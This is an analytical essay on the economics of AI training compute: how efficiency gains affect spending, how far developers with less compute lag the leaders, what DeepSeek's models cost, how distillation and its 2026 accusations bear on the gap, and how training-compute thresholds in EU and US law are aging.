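In the example, spending and efficiency are independent, but efficiency may affect how much developers spend. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute, and in early 2025 many commentators concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, responded by citing the Jevons paradox, the idea that people use more of a resource when they learn to use it more efficiently.

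Epoch AI agreed that spending would rise but thought the paradox was a poor reason to believe it. Most studies of modern energy use find that efficiency reduces total consumption, and better fuel economy in cars mainly saves drivers money. The effect on AI spending depends on how readily buyers replace other things with AI as it gets cheaper. When the price halves, total spending rises only if buyers use more than twice as much, and it falls if they use only slightly more.

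Epoch AI gave two reasons to expect spending to rise. First, better algorithms let developers get more performance from a very large run, which makes such runs more attractive. DeepSeek's main innovations should work at the largest scales, while distillation mostly helps others reach an existing level. Second, cheaper AI can take over work that companies now pay people to do. In the United States, workers' pay is about 60% of GDP and spending on computing hardware is about 0.6%, so if AI could do every job, spending would have room to grow about 100-fold relative to the economy.

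The example shows that the first reason is incomplete. Multiplying the budget by ten adds one point of performance both before and after an efficiency gain, so the gain alone does not make a larger run a better purchase. The leader has a reason to spend more only if the higher points are worth more than the lower ones. They could well be if they turn a chatbot into an agent that can do a day's work without help. If they only make a good chatbot slightly better, the leader would do better to hold performance steady and save money. Epoch AI accepts that its argument fails if deep learning stops producing valuable new abilities.

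The history of computers supports both possibilities. Between 1945 and 2006, the real cost of a computation fell more than a trillion-fold. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US GDP in 2000, then shrank relative to the economy after the dot-com crash. A forecast made in 1999 that spending would keep rising as computing got cheaper would soon have been wrong. Epoch AI suggests that people eventually had most of the computers they wanted.

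AI spending has so far kept rising. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, and H100 rents rose by about 60% in the year to October 2026, whereas falling demand would have lowered them. Customers are also paying more. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

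This is strong evidence against the prediction that efficiency would soon reduce spending, but weaker evidence that efficiency caused the increase. Larger training runs and competition for investors' money could have raised spending anyway, and nobody can observe what companies would have spent if algorithms had stopped improving in 2025.

Higher spending by the leaders can hurt a follower even if the follower's budget doesn't change. If rents rise 60%, $10 million buys 38% less computing. In the example, this adds about two and a half months to the follower's wait if the leader had already fixed its prices in a long contract.

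### When AI does the research

Research talent is harder to buy than chips. A company with 100 times its rival's budget cannot hire 100 times as many excellent researchers, but if AI systems can do the research, it can run 100 times as many of them. Pilz and colleagues noted in a 2023 footnote that leaders could use automated workers to further improve their own efficiency. Epoch AI made the same point in April 2026 and judged the effect at the time to be "maybe noticeable but not game-changing".

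Anthropic has since reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report from September 2026. Claude worked with people on more than 90% of it and did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

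Anthropic got the 26% figure by having its own models rate the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. A model's rating of how much another copy of itself contributed may be wrong, and the company has an interest in how the result looks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor such figures. The share also measures who directs the work, not how fast it goes.

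The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

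The main measurement was a 1.9-fold increase in the growth of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The increase was 1.4-fold when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document.

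Other figures sound more dramatic but need more interpretation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now produce eight times as much code as before. Thomas Kwa, in a post for METR (2026) that gives his own view, estimated what this means for a researcher's total output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula gives:

**8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the output**

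This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa also notes that research needs both labour and computing power for experiments, so progress speeds up by less than researchers' output does. If labour and computing power counted equally, 2.8 times the output with the same computing power would make research about 1.7 times as fast, which is within METR's range.

The need for experiments limits how far automation can go, but this doesn't help small developers, who have less compute both for running AI researchers and for testing the ideas those researchers produce. People are also a limit, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck. It also reports that Claude's choice of the next research step matched or beat a human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026,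 so people may become less of a constraint. In the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios, as The Decoder describes it, AI improves itself and only compute limits the pace.

Suppose automation doubles the leader's rate of progress in the example, so that the leader's efficiency grows 100-fold a year while the follower's still grows tenfold. Even with constant budgets, the lag increases by one year every year, about twice the effect of raising spending 3.5-fold. But if the follower gets each new method a year after the leader, the lag stays at two years, and if it gets them immediately, the lag falls to one. Automated research therefore increases the lag only to the extent that leaders can keep its results to themselves.

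Anthropic is trying to do so. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. Smaller developers can still rent the leaders' public models for their own research, but they can afford far fewer copies and can't use the stronger models that a leader keeps for internal use.

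## How closely developers with less compute have followed the leaders

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the lag formula implies that a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches each level of ability a year after the leader. Real followers have mostly been quicker, with measured lags from under two months to about eight months, depending on the models and tests.

### Measuring the lag

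Researchers measure a lag by scoring models on a common scale of ability and finding when a leading model first matched the follower's best score. In October 2025, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index, and in May 2026 it repeated the comparison for the first five months of that year. It has also compared Chinese models with American ones.

Others have used different tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro partly on private questions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to compare how long a task each group of models can do. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked at cybersecurity. The newest figures come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

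| Follower | Period or date | Compared on | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3.5 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models | Since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Nine benchmarks, some private | 8 months | CAISI |
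| Open-weight models | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot | 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 177 days | Raschka |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because studies use different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up. In its May 2026 study, Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark data, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch AI had required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag would have been six months instead of four. The study of Chinese models required a score within one point of the leader's, which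 partly explains why it found a longer lag.

The open-weight figures also include developers that had plenty of compute. Until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Epoch AI estimates that Meta used more compute to train its model (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) than Anthropic did (2.7 × 10^25 FLOP). The Chinese figure is therefore a better guide to how developers with less compute have done.

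The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Raschka gives lags at release, which were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, whereas Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in a period, including the days between releases.

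Private tests tend to show longer lags. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier, while those CAISI chose before seeing any results put it about level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. V4 Pro scored 97% on a public set of competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but 44% on a private test of rewriting command-line programs in another programming language, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

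An eight-month lag can mean a large difference in reliability. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, on a scale where 200 more points of ability triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

### Backward-looking and forward-looking lags

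All these figures are backward-looking lags, meaning the time since a leader had the ability that the follower has now. A forward-looking lag is the time a follower will take to reach the leader's present ability, and nobody can know it until the follower gets there. If both improve steadily at the same rate, the two lags are equal. If the leader has just made an unusually large advance, the forward-looking lag is longer, but the backward-looking lag will not reflect this for months.

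*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), estimates in two ways how far Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, trailed American models. The first compares it with earlier models. Its preliminary estimated score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 155.5, fell between the scores of two OpenAI models, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The second projects when a Chinese model would match the best American model then known, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was announced in April and had an estimated score of 161. If the trend for Chinese models as a whole continued, one would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview. Moonshot's own trend was steeper and gave December 2026, a lag of 8.6 months.

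A Chinese model may have matched Mythos Preview sooner. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scores about the same as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. In November, seven months after Mythos Preview, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. But Moonshot's models do better on Artificial Analysis' tests than on Epoch AI's. Using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives heavy weight to coding and agent tasks, scaling01 put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

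Extending a trend line on one index can therefore mislead. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to the lag of open-weight models on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin warned against the extrapolation because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the related Progress Index.

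The length of tasks that models can complete shows a similar problem. Mozilla found that it doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would eventually catch up. But METR's later estimate for the best public models is a doubling every 3.6 months, which is faster than either. If task length doubles every 5.5 months, a lag of 4.4 months means that open models can do seven-hour tasks when the leaders can do 12-hour ones.

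### A gap that moves in cycles

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single trend line fits, because the gap opens and closes in cycles. A leader finds a new way to make models more useful and jumps ahead, then other developers work out what it did and catch up. The analysis, written for SemiAnalysis, divides the history into three eras and scores each era's models on four benchmarks of the time.

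In the first era, developers mainly made models larger. Llama 2 scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first open model to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo was Llama 3.1 405B, in July 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo. The second era began in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched after 8.5 months. The era of agents began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed that model after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months.

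Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era. That trend rests on only three data points, and the choice of benchmarks was partly subjective. The catch-up time is also the time taken to match the first model of an era, and by then the leaders have released newer ones. The leaders have sped up too, releasing a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 in the second and every 51 in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals puts the followers about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 releases behind.

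SemiAnalysis' staff preferred Claude Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this partly to Anthropic's software around the model and partly to developers training models on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks.

### What DeepSeek's models cost

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a follower doing more with less compute. In December 2024 it reported that training V3 had taken 2.788 million H800-hours, which it priced at $5.576 million. Willison noted at the time that Meta had used 11 times as many chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. Many people took the $5.576 million as the full cost of building a leading model, and others suspected DeepSeek of hiding its actual spending.

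Ege Erdil of Epoch AI (2025) found no sign of under-reporting by DeepSeek. Training on 2,048 chips took 3.7 days per trillion tokens, or about 55 days for 14.8 trillion tokens. That implies a utilisation of about 23%, which is unremarkable. Erdil thought a run of this size could, if anything, have been cheaper.

DeepSeek's reported cost for V3 is accurate for what it covers, which is renting chips for the training run at $2 an hour, but it leaves out experiments, salaries and overheads. SemiAnalysis was confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, about 90 times the reported cost. DeepSeek also used that hardware for other models, so the total isn't the cost of V3, but it is closer to what a newcomer would need before attempting such a run. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* also warns against treating the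 cost of the final training run as the total.

DeepSeek built R1, released in January 2025, by applying reinforcement learning to V3. Erdil assumed 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions, 64 attempts at each question and 4,000 tokens per attempt. This comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and Erdil put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $1 million. DeepSeek later disclosed that this stage had cost less, $294,000 on 512 H800s, according to heise's *Deepseek-R1*. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about 12 days of training. Such a small sum was enough because V3 was already a strong base model.

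DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, about a tenth of its estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1. The figure for o1 is a guess based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little extra compute for post-training. Epoch AI grades its estimate for GPT-4o as speculative, meaning it could be off by a factor of about 31. With an error that large, o1 could have taken less compute than R1.

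DeepSeek also charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Erdil thought the difference came mostly from OpenAI's profit margin. He compared V3 with the leaders' base models and guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind in software efficiency, so its methods were probably no better than theirs.

### Inventing and copying

In an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho considered three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on their models' outputs. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

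Having less compute may encourage developers to invent. DeepSeek, for example, developed the reinforcement learning method GRPO and a way to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts. A follower can also take risks that a leader would avoid, because a failed idea wastes a much smaller training run. But leaders can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. Ho concludes that followers probably invent more slowly than leaders.

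Copying has a better record, but copies rarely match the original fully, and the evidence is mixed. The academic team that tried to reproduce AlphaFold 2 scored 80.3% on a measure of structural accuracy, against 90.2% for the original. Some of the companies that followed o1 with their own reasoning models used several times less compute. Anthropic may have been one of the fastest, and Ho had heard that it took about two weeks, but Anthropic was not short of compute. Z.ai and MiniMax have still had to pay for experiments despite copying.

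### Distillation and its limits

Training on a leader's outputs helps followers more clearly, because the leader has no better model to learn from. It also takes little data. DeepSeek used R1 to produce most of a set of 800,000 examples, about four billion tokens in all, and trained smaller models from other developers on it. The results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models were:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
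|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept 86% of R1's score on MATH, the easier mathematics test, but only 36% on AIME. Its science score was not far above the 25% that guessing would give on four-option questions. A developer that looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate how much of a large model's ability a small model can keep.

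The largest student scored 87–97% as high as its teacher, but it wasn't cheap to build from scratch. If Alibaba trained it on the same 18 trillion tokens as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, its pre-training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than V3's. Training it for one pass on R1's examples would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP and cost less than $2,000 at the worked example's rates. Distillation replaced the work of teaching the model to reason but didn't reduce the cost of pre-training.

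Ho guesses from rough evidence that distillation can cut compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods used to train it. OpenAI's mini models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

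A follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning to build strong agents. Ho concludes that the three methods shrink a tenfold compute gap severalfold but probably don't close it. He calls his evidence limited and allows that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models is possible.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract over 16 million exchanges from Claude, as Lv and Zhang report in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said it had shortened development and reduced the cost of training.

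China's Ministry of Commerce rejected this the same week. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depended on abilities extracted from American models.

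The two governments are partly arguing about different things. Even if distillation is common, these companies may not have had permission to do it. Evidence that they collected outputs also doesn't show how much their models gained, which is hard to measure from outside. Some researchers check whether a student model's writing contains phrases that the teacher model uses often, and such tests suggest that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Google's. But Ho isn't sure how much weight these tests deserve, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

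The reported number of exchanges is large for post-training but small for pre-training. If each exchange contained about 10,000 tokens, as one researcher suggested to explain MiniMax's use of Claude, 16 million exchanges would contain 160 billion tokens. Even divided among three companies, that is far more than the four billion tokens used to teach the Qwen students to reason, but the total is only about 1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. The exchanges could therefore have saved the companies much of the cost of finding out how a good agent behaves, but not the main cost of pre-training.

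If the accusations are right, these companies did not build their models from scratch. The agencies say that DeepSeek used outputs from American models for both V3 and R1, so even the $5.6 million run may have depended on research others had paid for. Developers can follow cheaply in this way only while a leader keeps spending and keeps its models available. For a developer that would not or could not use a leader's outputs, losing a threefold saving would add about six months to the lag if efficiency grows tenfold a year, and a year if it grows threefold.

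### Why the lag is shorter than the budgets suggest

The lag formula can be turned round to show how much there is to explain. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute:

| Measured lag | Yearly growth in efficiency needed to explain it | Or the real disadvantage, if efficiency grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10,000-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 4 months | 1,000-fold | 2.2-fold |
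| 7 months | 52-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 8 months | 32-fold | 4.6-fold |

General progress in efficiency can't explain lags of three or four months, because it would have to be about 1,000-fold a year, and no credible estimate is anywhere near that. It could just about explain lags of seven or eight months if the rate were at the top of Ho's range of 2- to 50-fold a year. At his central rate of tenfold a year, something else has reduced the followers' disadvantage by a factor of two to six.

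If Ho is right that copying and distillation narrow the gap several-fold, they would be enough to explain how closely developers with less compute have followed the leaders. Rising budgets could also explain it, since a follower's lag stays constant if its spending grows as fast as the leader's. Ho thinks the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers has changed little. According to Lv and Zhang, Z.ai's adjusted yearly loss grew from $14 million to $362 million over three years, and MiniMax lost $512 million in the first nine months of 2025.

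Little of that money seems to have gone into larger final runs during 2025. Epoch AI estimates training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Compute rose less than twofold in those 13 months, while the score on the Capabilities Index rose from 133 to 148. Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of its score with roughly an eleventh of the compute, though the estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative. Better data, more reinforcement learning and distillation must have produced most of the improvement. Run sizes may have grown since then. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as the original Kimi K2.

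Measurement error may explain some of the shortfall. Epoch AI warns that open models do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and that it can't score models the leaders haven't released. Leaders may also wait longer than followers to release a finished model. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, it took 114 days to release Fable 5. Only the difference between the leaders' delays and the followers' affects the measured lag, and scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing adds about a month. Adding one to four months of extra delay to the eight-month lag on private tests gives nine months to a year, close to what the budget model predicts for a tenfold gap.

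This makes benchmarks and delayed releases a more important explanation than the headline lags suggest. Distillation could still have helped followers a lot, because efficiency may be growing more slowly than tenfold a year. In that case, the predicted lag would be well over a year, and followers have done much better than their compute would allow. Telling the two explanations apart would require better estimates of software progress and of the compute both sides use.

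None of these followers is small. DeepSeek had hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, Alibaba and Amazon are among the world's largest companies, and MiniMax spent over $400 million a year. A university or start-up with $10 million faces a gap much wider than tenfold, so the measured lags do not apply to it. It can still get a capable model quickly by downloading one that a much richer developer paid to train. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

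## When a fixed ability could come within a smaller budget, and what policy follows

A university or start-up that wants to train a powerful system from scratch, instead of downloading one, has to wait until the cost falls to what it can pay. The lag formula gives the wait if the starting cost replaces the leader's budget:

**years = log(starting cost ÷ budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)**

Suppose the final training run for a future agent, or for AGI, costs $1 billion when a leading company first does it. The table shows how that cost would fall at three rates from the trend studies. Better chips alone would divide it by 1.49 each year. Adding threefold or tenfold yearly software progress would divide it by 4.5 or 15 each year instead.

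| Yearly fall in cost | Years to $100 million | Years to $10 million | Years to $1 million | Years to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49-fold | 5.8 | 11.5 | 17.3 | 23.1 |
| 4.5-fold | 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| 15-fold | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

These waits assume that the follower knows exactly what to train. If it has to repeat enough experiments to bring its total bill to ten times the cost of the training run, roughly OpenAI's ratio in 2024, each wait moves one column to the right. That adds 5.8 years with better chips alone, 1.5 years at the 4.5-fold rate and 0.9 years at the 15-fold rate. A developer with $10 million would then wait 17.3, 4.6 or 2.6 years, respectively.

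Even the longer waits are optimistic, because they are based on every cost falling as fast as that of the final run, and salaries don't fall that way. Employing twenty researchers for a year at $330,000 each, the pay that Cottier and colleagues assumed, would cost $6.6 million and leave $3.4 million of a $10 million budget for computing. At the 4.5-fold rate, the smaller computing budget adds about nine months to the wait.

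### What could break the projection

The rate of software progress is the largest source of error. MIRI's catch-up study estimates it at 2- to 200-fold a year, with 80% confidence. Combined with better chips, that range puts a $10 million run between ten months and just over four years away. At the 2.5-fold rate of the GPT-2 reproductions, the wait is five years.

All these rates come from abilities that developers already had, and they may not hold for a new one. A new ability might depend on knowing many facts, which small models store poorly, or on long reinforcement learning runs, for which nobody has measured a trend. Forethought gives a more general reason for doubt. If many improvements help only above a certain amount of compute, each increase in the size of training runs gives researchers new methods to find, and those methods could bring larger or smaller gains than the previous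 ones.

The projection also measures time from when the follower learns how to build the system. If a leader keeps an essential method secret, cheaper computing helps the follower only by lowering the cost of the experiments needed to rediscover it.

Chip shortages would cause smaller delays. Another year like the last, with rents rising 60% instead of chips improving by 49%, would add about seven months to the wait at the 4.5-fold rate and four months at the 15-fold rate. A lasting slowdown in chip improvement would most affect the projection based on hardware alone. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that, on some measures, the long improvement in semiconductors has already stalled or will soon reach physical limits.

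A developer that can afford to train a system may still be unable to run it at scale. Ord guesses that a model uses a million tokens to do an hour and a half of human work. At xAI's 2025 price of $15 per million tokens, an hour of such work costs about $10. A thousand copies each doing 2,000 hours of such work a year would cost $20 million a year, twice the price of the training run in the $10 million example. The price of using models is falling too, but Pilz and colleagues point out that a leader can still run more copies, or faster ones, after followers have matched its model's performance.

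### How far efficiency could still rise

Nobody knows where software progress will stop, but Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives what it calls a rough estimate that better software could make a given amount of computing about 10^12 times as productive.

The estimate begins with the 10^24 FLOP that a human brain performs over a lifetime of learning. Forethought supposes that a future GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train and that each of its operations would be about as useful as one of the brain's. Training as efficiently as a person learns would then take 10^5 times less compute. Forethought adds a further factor of 10^4 to 10^10 for improving on the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to build brains within biological constraints. Multiplying the two factors gives a total of 10^9 to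 10^15, with 10^12 in the middle. The second factor is mostly judgement, since nobody has built a learner more efficient than a person.

Chips have less room to improve. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that current technology could become about 200 times as energy-efficient. Physics sets the ultimate limit for ordinary computing, because erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy. If each operation takes about ten erasures, a chip could perform at most 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about a million times the 10^13 or so that today's best chips achieve. Energy makes up only about a tenth of the cost of a training run, so improving energy efficiency by some factor need not cut the total cost by the same factor.

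Estimates of the brain's computation provide a check on the projection for human-level AI. At the worked example's rates, $1 billion buys about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. When that run costs $10 million, better software will have reduced its computation to around 10^25 FLOP, about ten times the estimate for a human lifetime. When it costs $100,000, it will use about 5 × 10^23 FLOP at the 4.5-fold rate or 2 × 10^23 at the 15-fold rate, both less than the lifetime estimate. The table's last column therefore assumes that developers can train AGI with less computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime. That may be possible, but there is no example of it, and the estimate for the brain could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

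The brain proves that general intelligence can run on little power. *But won't we run out of data*, a page on the website for the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts a whole person's energy use at about 100 watts. Over 32 years, that comes to about 28,000 kilowatt-hours, or $2,800 of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

Most of the brain's advantage may come from how it learns. If it performs 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts, it gets about 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, only five times Forethought's figure for today's chips. Its much larger advantage is that it needs far fewer operations. That supports Byrnes's view that a learning algorithm requiring far less compute could exist, but doesn't indicate when one might be found.

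### Rules based on training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need special scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, and lets the European Commission designate other models too. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the EU rule by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

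Ideally, regulators would limit what a model can do, but they can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why compute is an appealing substitute. A developer can calculate it before training, inspectors can check it by monitoring chips, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. But better data or algorithms can produce a more capable model with less compute, and researchers know little about how much ability extra compute adds after pre-training.

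A fixed training-compute threshold covers more models every year. GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP, when only a leading company could afford such a run. At the worked example's rates, a run of that size now costs about $22 million, and the largest runs probably use 200 to 300 times as much compute.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how quickly the numbers will grow. It projects the compute of the largest run in each year from investment, chip performance and the length of training. It then spreads the year's other models below that run in the same pattern as in the past. For the higher line of 10^26 FLOP, the three scenarios give:

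| Scenario | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

More models than this will pass the EU's lower threshold, because the forecast counts only "notable" models, such as those that set records or have many users. It also counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, since R1 was built from V3. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but classed only 156 as notable.

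Epoch AI had not revised the forecast by May 2026. The forecast's median scenario assumed that the compute used in the largest run would grow 4.6-fold a year, slightly less than the fivefold growth Epoch AI reported in November 2026. The forecast still looks reasonable, at least on this input.

The EU has discussed changing its compute threshold. An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among its priorities, according to LexisNexis (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April, Bertuzzi (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had asked for an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The EU did amend the AI Act in May, postponing deadlines for high-risk systems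 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). In October, Rijo still gave the threshold as 10^25 FLOP.

As training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models will also fall below the same threshold. Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, is already well under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If better software makes training three times as efficient each year, developers could match a model that takes 2 × 10^27 FLOP today with less than 10^25 in about five years. With a tenfold improvement each year, it would take a little over two years.

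Changing the compute threshold can fix only one of these problems. Raising it would keep the number of covered models manageable but leave out more of the capable small ones. Lowering it as the compute needed for a fixed ability falls would soon cover a huge number of models. If the EU had cut its threshold threefold every year since GPT-4's release, it would now be about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, low enough to cover SmolLM3, a model that runs on a phone.

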